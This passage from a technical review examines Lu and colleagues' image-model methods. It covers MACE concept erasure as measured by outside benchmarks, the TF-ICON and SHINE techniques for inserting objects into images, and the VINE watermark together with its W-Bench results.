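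| Objects | 5.7 / 98.6 | 23.2 / 70.5 | 94.4 / 91.6 | 94.5 / 79.4 |
| Celebrities | 10.3 / 97.3 | 92.5 / 97.6 | 78.7 / 89.9 | 82.2 / 89.5 |
| Artistic styles | 32.2 / 96.4 | 89.1 / 93.1 | 67.5 / 62.4 | 68.7 / 58.1 |
| Unsafe content | 47.1 / 81.4 | 60.6 / 65.5 | 95.1 / 95.3 | 63.1 / 57.0 |
| Logos | 57.3 / 89.8 | 84.2 / 89.5 | 43.5 / 36.9 | 39.2 / 34.7 |

The object results are the most informative. MACE almost completely stops the model from drawing a dog when the prompt contains the word. With a long description, the object still appears in 29.5% of pictures, down from 76.8% before erasure. MACE therefore weakens more than the link between the word and the image, but much of the model's knowledge remains accessible. Of the four rivals, only UCE does better on these descriptions, scoring 73.8, where higher is better. MACE has the best score on synonyms, 90.5.

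MACE's score of 97.6 for descriptions of celebrities is weak evidence that it works, because the unmodified model already scores 92.5. Stable Diffusion v1.4 rarely draws the right celebrity from a description, so there was almost nothing to erase. The same is true, to a slightly lesser extent, of styles and logos. For unsafe content, however, the original model produced the concept from long descriptions in 39.4% of pictures, and MACE lowered that only to 34.5%. This is MACE's worst result, and it is for the kind of content that worries people most about these models.

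MACE is much better than its rivals at preserving other artists' styles. After it erases one style, the classifier still recognises similar styles in 58.1% of pictures, compared with 30.2% for UCE, the next best. MACE also has the highest retention score for celebrities, but that score is higher than the unmodified model's. Erasing one celebrity should not make a model better at drawing others, so something other than erasure must be affecting the score.

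The object classifier is another source of uncertainty. The Osaka researchers labelled a sample of pictures by hand for four objects, and the classifier matched their labels 97.0% of the time on the unmodified model's pictures but only 68.1% on MACE's. Erasure often leaves half-formed or ambiguous objects, which are hard to classify. The small gap between MACE and UCE on long descriptions may therefore not reflect a real difference.

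*EMMA* also reports that MACE takes between 4.3 and 19.2 seconds to generate a picture, depending on the domain, compared with about 2.5 seconds for the original model. The method itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the same paper finds that both need the same amount of computation per picture. The Osaka researchers attribute such differences to the software around the models.

### What happens to similar concepts

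Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, look more closely at damage to neighbouring concepts. Their benchmark, EraseBench, comes mainly from Google and has over 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the erased one. They prompt the model for a tiger after erasing "cat", for example, and for the moon after erasing "sun", because "sun" and "moon" often occur together.

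In the test with visually similar objects, MACE lowered recognition of the erased object from 86.5% to 15.6% and of its synonyms from 90.2% to 37.7%. Recognition of the similar objects, which the model should still have been able to draw, fell from 85.0% to 66.4%. That is far below the 97.35% in the MACE paper's own object test, probably in large part because the objects to be kept in that test were less similar to the erased one. For example, a model with cats erased had to draw airplanes and trucks as well as dogs, which is easier than drawing a closer match such as tigers.

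Even so, MACE compares well with the four other methods. It has the best overall score for artists and for concepts that belong to a common category, such as goldfish and koi, and is second for pairs like sun and moon. But Amara and colleagues also report that MACE often produces pictures unrelated to the prompt, and they conclude that these techniques are not ready for deployment. One of their settings may have hurt MACE: they used an empty prompt for every method that needs a substitute concept, whereas Lu and colleagues chose something suitable, such as sky for airplane. Their test therefore shows how MACE performs without a chosen substitute, which may be how a hurried user would run it.

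Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested MACE and six other methods on 33 concepts that a company might want to remove, such as Mickey Mouse. They used 16,000 prompts for each concept, whereas by their count MACE's own tests used five. Some of the prompts are translations into five other European languages, and others test whether erasing a character leaves the rest of the scene intact. No method came first on every measure. With so many prompts, the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the number of prompts doesn't correct for errors by the automatic judge, which identified characters and styles correctly only about 83% of the time.

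### Longer lists

All three benchmarks test the erasure of one concept at a time. They show a good deal about how thorough and precise MACE is, but they don't test the mass erasure it is named for, which removes a hundred concepts at once. Most of the evidence on that still comes from researchers who propose erasure methods, including Lu's own group.

*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaPre, one of the newer methods for erasing long lists of concepts. Like MACE's merging step, it limits conflicts between the edits for different concepts and calculates the new weights with a direct formula. It also finds the parameters most relevant to each target, to protect similar concepts. Unlike MACE, it needs no example pictures or separately trained modules. Deng and colleagues report that it can erase up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method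 before image quality becomes unacceptable, though the size of that lead depends on where they set the limit.

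## Inserting objects into images and watermarking them

Concept erasure limits what a model can generate. Lu's other main projects, TF-ICON, SHINE and VINE, deal with pictures that already exist.

### TF-ICON: inserting an object without training

Pasting a panda from a photograph into a pencil drawing leaves a photographic panda on a sketched background. In 2023, other methods based on diffusion models either retrained the model on examples of insertions or tuned it to each new object. Both approaches took a lot of computation, and the retrained models did poorly on kinds of pictures missing from their new training data.

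In *TF-ICON*, Lu, Liu and Kong (2023) showed that Stable Diffusion can insert an object into an image without further training. The user supplies the background, a photograph of the object, a mask marking where the object should go, and a short prompt such as "a pencil drawing of a panda".

A diffusion model starts from noise, so TF-ICON first has to find the noise from which the model would rebuild each of the two pictures. It does this by inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards from the picture to pure noise. In practice, denoising from that noise doesn't reproduce the original picture exactly, and the error is often larger under classifier-free guidance. Lu and colleagues reduced the error with a more accurate numerical solver and a special prompt.

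An empty prompt seems the obvious choice, since it asks for nothing. But the text encoder still receives markers for the start, the end and the unused places of the prompt, and these have different vectors. The "exceptional prompt" in TF-ICON puts the same token in every place and leaves out the information about word order. All the word vectors are then identical, and so all of them have the same value vector $v$. In a cross-attention layer, region $i$ of the image therefore receives

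$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v = v \sum_j a_{ij} = v,$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. Every region gets the same push, whatever it contains, so the prompt no longer disturbs the pattern of the picture. The choice of token hardly matters: Lu and colleagues tried 100 of them on 150 images and got almost the same error each time.

They tested inversion on 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection. The average pixel error of the rebuilt pictures was 0.030 with the exceptional prompt, 0.120 with an empty prompt and 0.122 with the photograph's own caption. Classifier-free guidance raised the error with the caption to 0.150. Compressing and expanding the pictures without inversion also gives an error of 0.030, so by this measure the exceptional prompt leaves almost no room for improvement.

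### Combining the two pictures

TF-ICON builds the starting noise for the new picture from three parts. It uses the object's noise inside the object's outline, the background's noise outside the user's mask, and fresh random noise between the outline and the edge of the mask. The random noise lets the model generate a smooth transition.

This alone does not preserve the look of either picture. TF-ICON therefore also controls self-attention, the part of the model through which regions of an image influence each other. Take a picture divided into 16 patches, with the object going into the four in the middle. The self-attention map is a table of 16 by 16 weights that determines how much each patch draws on every other. TF-ICON fills it from three sources:

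- The 16 weights among the four object patches come from the object's photograph.
- The 144 weights among the other twelve patches come from the background.
- The remaining 96 weights link object and background, and TF-ICON calculates them by comparing the two pictures. They should carry the pencil strokes over to the panda.

To get these weights, the software rebuilds both original pictures alongside the new one. It imposes the combined map during the first 60% of the process, when the layout forms. The model then fills in the details without the map. At every step, the software also restores the background outside the mask.

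For the main comparison, 50 people recruited through Amazon each ranked the results of five methods on 40 tasks, with five points for first place and one for last. TF-ICON averaged 4.175 points, and the next-best method, DCCF, averaged 3.583. The lead was largest for pencil sketches (4.571 against 3.297) and small for photographs (4.108 against 3.838). Lu and colleagues had removed tasks in which plain pasting already looked natural. That makes sense for a test of difficult cases, but it probably widened the gap, because DCCF works by adjusting the colours of pasted objects.

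The automatic measures give less support to one part of the design, the weights that link object and background. Adding them left the similarity between the inserted object and its reference almost unchanged, at 81.63 against 81.64. Lu and colleagues argue from example pictures that the weights help when the style changes. The measures would not detect such a benefit because they cover only photographs.

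TF-ICON's main limitation is that the object keeps the viewpoint of its reference picture. A car photographed from the side stays in side view, even on a road that leads away from the viewer. The object's attention map fixes both its layout and its appearance, and loosening this control to allow another view often spoils the object's likeness to the reference.

### SHINE: dropping inversion

SHINE, which Lu and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, does not use inversion. Inversion locks the pose, and it also works badly on Flux because Flux's developers trained it to imitate the result of guidance in a single pass. Models trained this way are hard to run backwards accurately.

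SHINE first uses a vision-language model to describe the object in words. An inpainting model, which fills in a masked part of a picture, then generates something that fits the description. This might be a generic brown dog, but one that sits naturally on the sofa. SHINE adds noise to this picture and starts denoising from there, so the pose comes from the scene instead of the reference photograph.

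The next task is to turn the generic dog into the user's dog. SHINE uses a second version of Flux for this, with an add-on that conveys what the particular object looks like. The add-on can be a general-purpose adapter that takes a reference picture, or a LoRA module trained on the object. Lu and colleagues then adjust the noisy image $z_t$ itself, leaving the model's weights alone, to reduce

$$\left\| v_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t, t, c, z^{\text{subj}}) - v_\theta(\tilde z_t, t, c) \right\|^2 .$$

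Here $v$ is the direction in which a model would move the image, $\theta$ is the original model, and $\theta+\Delta\theta$ is the model with the add-on. The prompt is $c$, the reference picture is $z^{\text{subj}}$, and $\tilde z_t$ is the noisy image before any adjustment. The second term stays fixed and preserves the layout, while the first can only produce images of the user's dog. Lu and colleagues compare this to using a model that can only generate cats to imitate a photograph of a dog, which produces a cat in the dog's pose. With the adapter, they apply this adjustment only in the first three denoising steps.

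Two further parts of SHINE improve image quality. One blurs the image queries in attention to produce a deliberately poor prediction, then steers generation away from it. The other uses the mask from the attention maps to blend the object and background in the early steps, then switches back to the user's rectangle because a tight outline could cut off shadows and reflections.

Lu and colleagues compared SHINE with 11 other methods on an existing set of 220 insertions and on ComplexCompo, their own set of 300. ComplexCompo includes scenes with dim light, hard shadows and water. Fifty participants each ranked 13 results on each of 50 tasks. SHINE's average rank was 1.52 with a LoRA module and 2.30 with the adapter, compared with 2.94 for UniCombine, the next-best method, and 8.36 for TF-ICON.

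The automatic scores are closer. DreamSim measures visual difference and is designed to match human judgement, with lower scores being better. On ComplexCompo, the LoRA version scored 0.3542, the adapter version 0.4294, and AnyDoor, a method that needed training, 0.4493. On the older set, the adapter version was barely ahead of AnyDoor (0.3730 against 0.3764), and AnyDoor scored highest on one common measure of likeness. Lu and colleagues say that AnyDoor tends to paste the object in almost unchanged, which raises its score on such measures even when the lighting is wrong.

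Much of SHINE's advantage thus depends on the LoRA module, which needs extra training for each object. Lu and colleagues call the whole framework training-free, a label that fits the adapter version better. If the written description gives the wrong colour for an object, SHINE usually keeps that colour in the finished picture, a weakness TF-ICON lacks.

### VINE: a watermark that survives AI editing

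Tools that redraw a photograph convincingly also tend to destroy any watermark in it, because even when a user asks for a small change, the model often invisibly alters the rest of the picture. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this damage with a benchmark called W-Bench and designed a watermark called VINE to withstand it, in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (ICLR 2025). VINE works on any picture, including photographs, whereas many earlier watermarks for AI images work only on pictures that the model generates.

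VINE's encoder network hides a 100-bit message in a picture without visibly changing it, and its decoder network reads the message back. Developers usually train such networks by damaging the marked picture before decoding it, so that the encoder learns to hide the message where it will survive. An AI editor would be the natural choice for doing that damage here, but it can take more memory than is available, because training would have to trace its corrections back through dozens of denoising steps.

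Lu and colleagues looked for a distortion that affects images much as AI editing does but takes less computation. Any picture can be described as a sum of coarse patterns, such as a sky that gradually darkens, and fine ones, such as the texture of grass. They added a known pattern to 1,000 images at a coarse, medium or fine scale, edited the images with and without the pattern, and compared the results. AI editing mostly removed the medium and fine patterns but left the coarse ones largely intact. Pixelation and out-of-focus blur had a similar effect, while JPEG compression and changes in colour saturation did not. Because blurring takes almost no computation, they trained VINE against several kinds of blur, along with the usual noise and compression. The encoder learns to put the message into coarse patterns, which also largely survive AI editing.

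However, a strong coarse pattern is easier to see. To hide it better, Lu and colleagues built the encoder from SDXL-Turbo, an image generator that needs only one denoising step. They added a small network that merges the message with the image before it enters the generator, and direct connections that carry fine detail past the compression stage. Training first puts most weight on reading the message correctly. Once the decoder gets 85% of the bits right, the weight shifts towards making the watermarked image look like the original.

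The result is VINE-Base. To make VINE-Robust, Lu and colleagues trained VINE-Base further, with a real AI editor, Instruct-Pix2Pix, editing the images after the message was hidden and before it was read. They avoided the memory problem by calculating corrections as if the editor had left the picture unchanged. This crude approximation fails at the start of training but works on a model that can already hide messages.

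### How detection works

After an edit, the decoder rarely recovers all 100 bits, so detection depends on a threshold for how many bits must match. A low threshold would produce false alarms, and wrongly telling people that their picture carries someone else's watermark can harm them. W-Bench therefore reports how many watermarked pictures each method detects when at most 0.1% of unmarked ones are wrongly flagged.

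Suppose the decoder's output for an unmarked picture is like 100 coin flips. About 50 bits will match the message by chance. The probability of at least 66 matches is

$$\sum_{i=66}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.0009,$$

or just under 0.1%, while for 65 matches it is about 0.18%. The threshold is therefore 66. If an edit leaves each bit with an 80% chance of being right, the decoder will detect nearly every marked picture. At 60%, it will detect only about 13% of them.

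SSL, one of the methods in W-Bench, often matched more than 70% of the bits on unmarked pictures, where random guessing would match about half, so it needs a much higher threshold. Lu and colleagues therefore ran every decoder on the original pictures too, and they warn that a high share of correct bits does not by itself make a watermark reliable.

### Results on W-Bench

W-Bench covers 11 existing methods and seven editing models or algorithms. The table compares VINE with three of its strongest competitors. Fidelity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, between the original and watermarked images, and a higher figure means a less visible watermark. The other columns give the percentage of watermarked images detected. UltraEdit and MagicBrush edit a whole image from a written instruction, while ControlNet redraws only a masked part.

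| Method | Fidelity (dB) | UltraEdit, whole picture | MagicBrush | ControlNet inpainting | Video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE-Base | 40.51 | 80.90 | 89.29 | 89.68 | 25.44 |
| VINE-Robust | 37.34 | 86.86 | 94.58 | 93.04 | 36.33 |
| StegaStamp | 29.65 | 51.24 | 91.18 | 99.06 | 30.85 |
| SepMark | 35.48 | 51.84 | 82.58 | 97.14 | 8.81 |
| TrustMark | 41.27 | 43.48 | 85.90 | 59.78 | 39.60 |

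VINE-Robust's clearest success is against UltraEdit on whole pictures, where 86.86% of its watermarks remain detectable, compared with 51.24% of StegaStamp's. VINE-Robust did not train on UltraEdit, so this result is better evidence of its robustness than its 97.46% on Instruct-Pix2Pix, which it trained with. Its watermarks are also far less visible than StegaStamp's. StegaStamp changes the picture roughly six times as much, measured by squared error (a difference of 7.69 decibels), and leaves dark blotches.

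StegaStamp and SepMark watermarks survive ControlNet inpainting better than VINE's, though SepMark carries only 30 bits. TrustMark's watermarks are harder to see than VINE-Robust's, as measured in decibels. They also survive slightly more often when Stable Video Diffusion turns a still picture into a video, though no method does well on that test. Lu and colleagues found that this process weakens patterns at every scale, probably because objects and the camera move and the layout changes. With an older video model, MAGE+, VINE-Robust's watermark was still detectable in 91.35% of cases, so the result depends heavily on the video model.

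The experiments with parts of VINE removed show where its strengths come from:

| Version | Fidelity (dB) | Detected after UltraEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple encoder, no blur in training | 38.21 | 32.62 |
| Simple encoder, with blur | 35.85 | 62.14 |
| The same, trained further with an AI editor | 31.24 | 84.60 |
| VINE-Robust without pretraining | 35.18 | 84.66 |
| VINE-Robust | 37.34 | 86.86 |

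Training with blur nearly doubles the simple encoder's detection rate, and further training with an AI editor adds 22 points. Both steps make the watermark more visible, but the large encoder reverses most of that effect, even when it starts from random weights. Starting from the pretrained SDXL-Turbo improves image quality by another 2.16 decibels but detection by only 2.2 points, and the difference in detection is even smaller in the other three editing tests.

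In the paper's abstract, Lu and colleagues credit the pretrained generator with making the mark both less visible and more robust. Their experiment supports the first claim much better than the second, and they write in discussing it that robustness did not change. Pretraining may still help indirectly, since a developer could trade the gain in image quality for a stronger mark. The large encoder needs about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 2 for StegaStamp, but marks a picture in under a tenth of a second.

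### Tests by other researchers

No peer-reviewed test of VINE by an outside group has turned up so far. The available comparisons come from preprints that promote other methods.

*WaTeRFlow* (2025), which presents a watermark for pictures that people turn into videos, broadly confirms that VINE is robust. In frames from a version of Stable Video Diffusion, VINE had the highest share of correct bits of any method except the preprint's own. This doesn't contradict W-Bench, where TrustMark did better on video, because correct bits are an easier standard than detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. But *WaTeRFlow* also reports relatively low fidelity for VINE, with strong noise along the edges of the marked picture that stays visible around the borders of the video. This is a more serious criticism, because image quality is supposed to be one of VINE's main advantages.

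*RDSplat* (2025) tests watermarks on three-dimensional scenes that a user can view from any angle. VINE was trained on flat pictures, and its decoder unsurprisingly failed when the software rendered a scene from a new viewpoint. On AI edits, VINE had the higher average, but RDSplat's method did better on some individual edits.

Later work treats VINE and W-Bench as reference points. The newer benchmark *WARP* (2026) lists W-Bench among its predecessors. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) repeats VINE-Robust's result for video. It concludes that no method yet combines broad coverage of image generators, efficient checking and lasting marks, and adds that a readable mark is only as useful as the records it points to. For example, a photographer whose 100 bits survive every edit still needs a trustworthy register that links those bits to a name.

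*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) presents SafeMark, a method that changes the AI editor instead of the watermark, training the editor to leave watermarks readable. The paper tests it on three watermarks, including VINE. SafeMark could protect watermarks too weak to survive ordinary editing, but only if the developers of editing tools adopt it.
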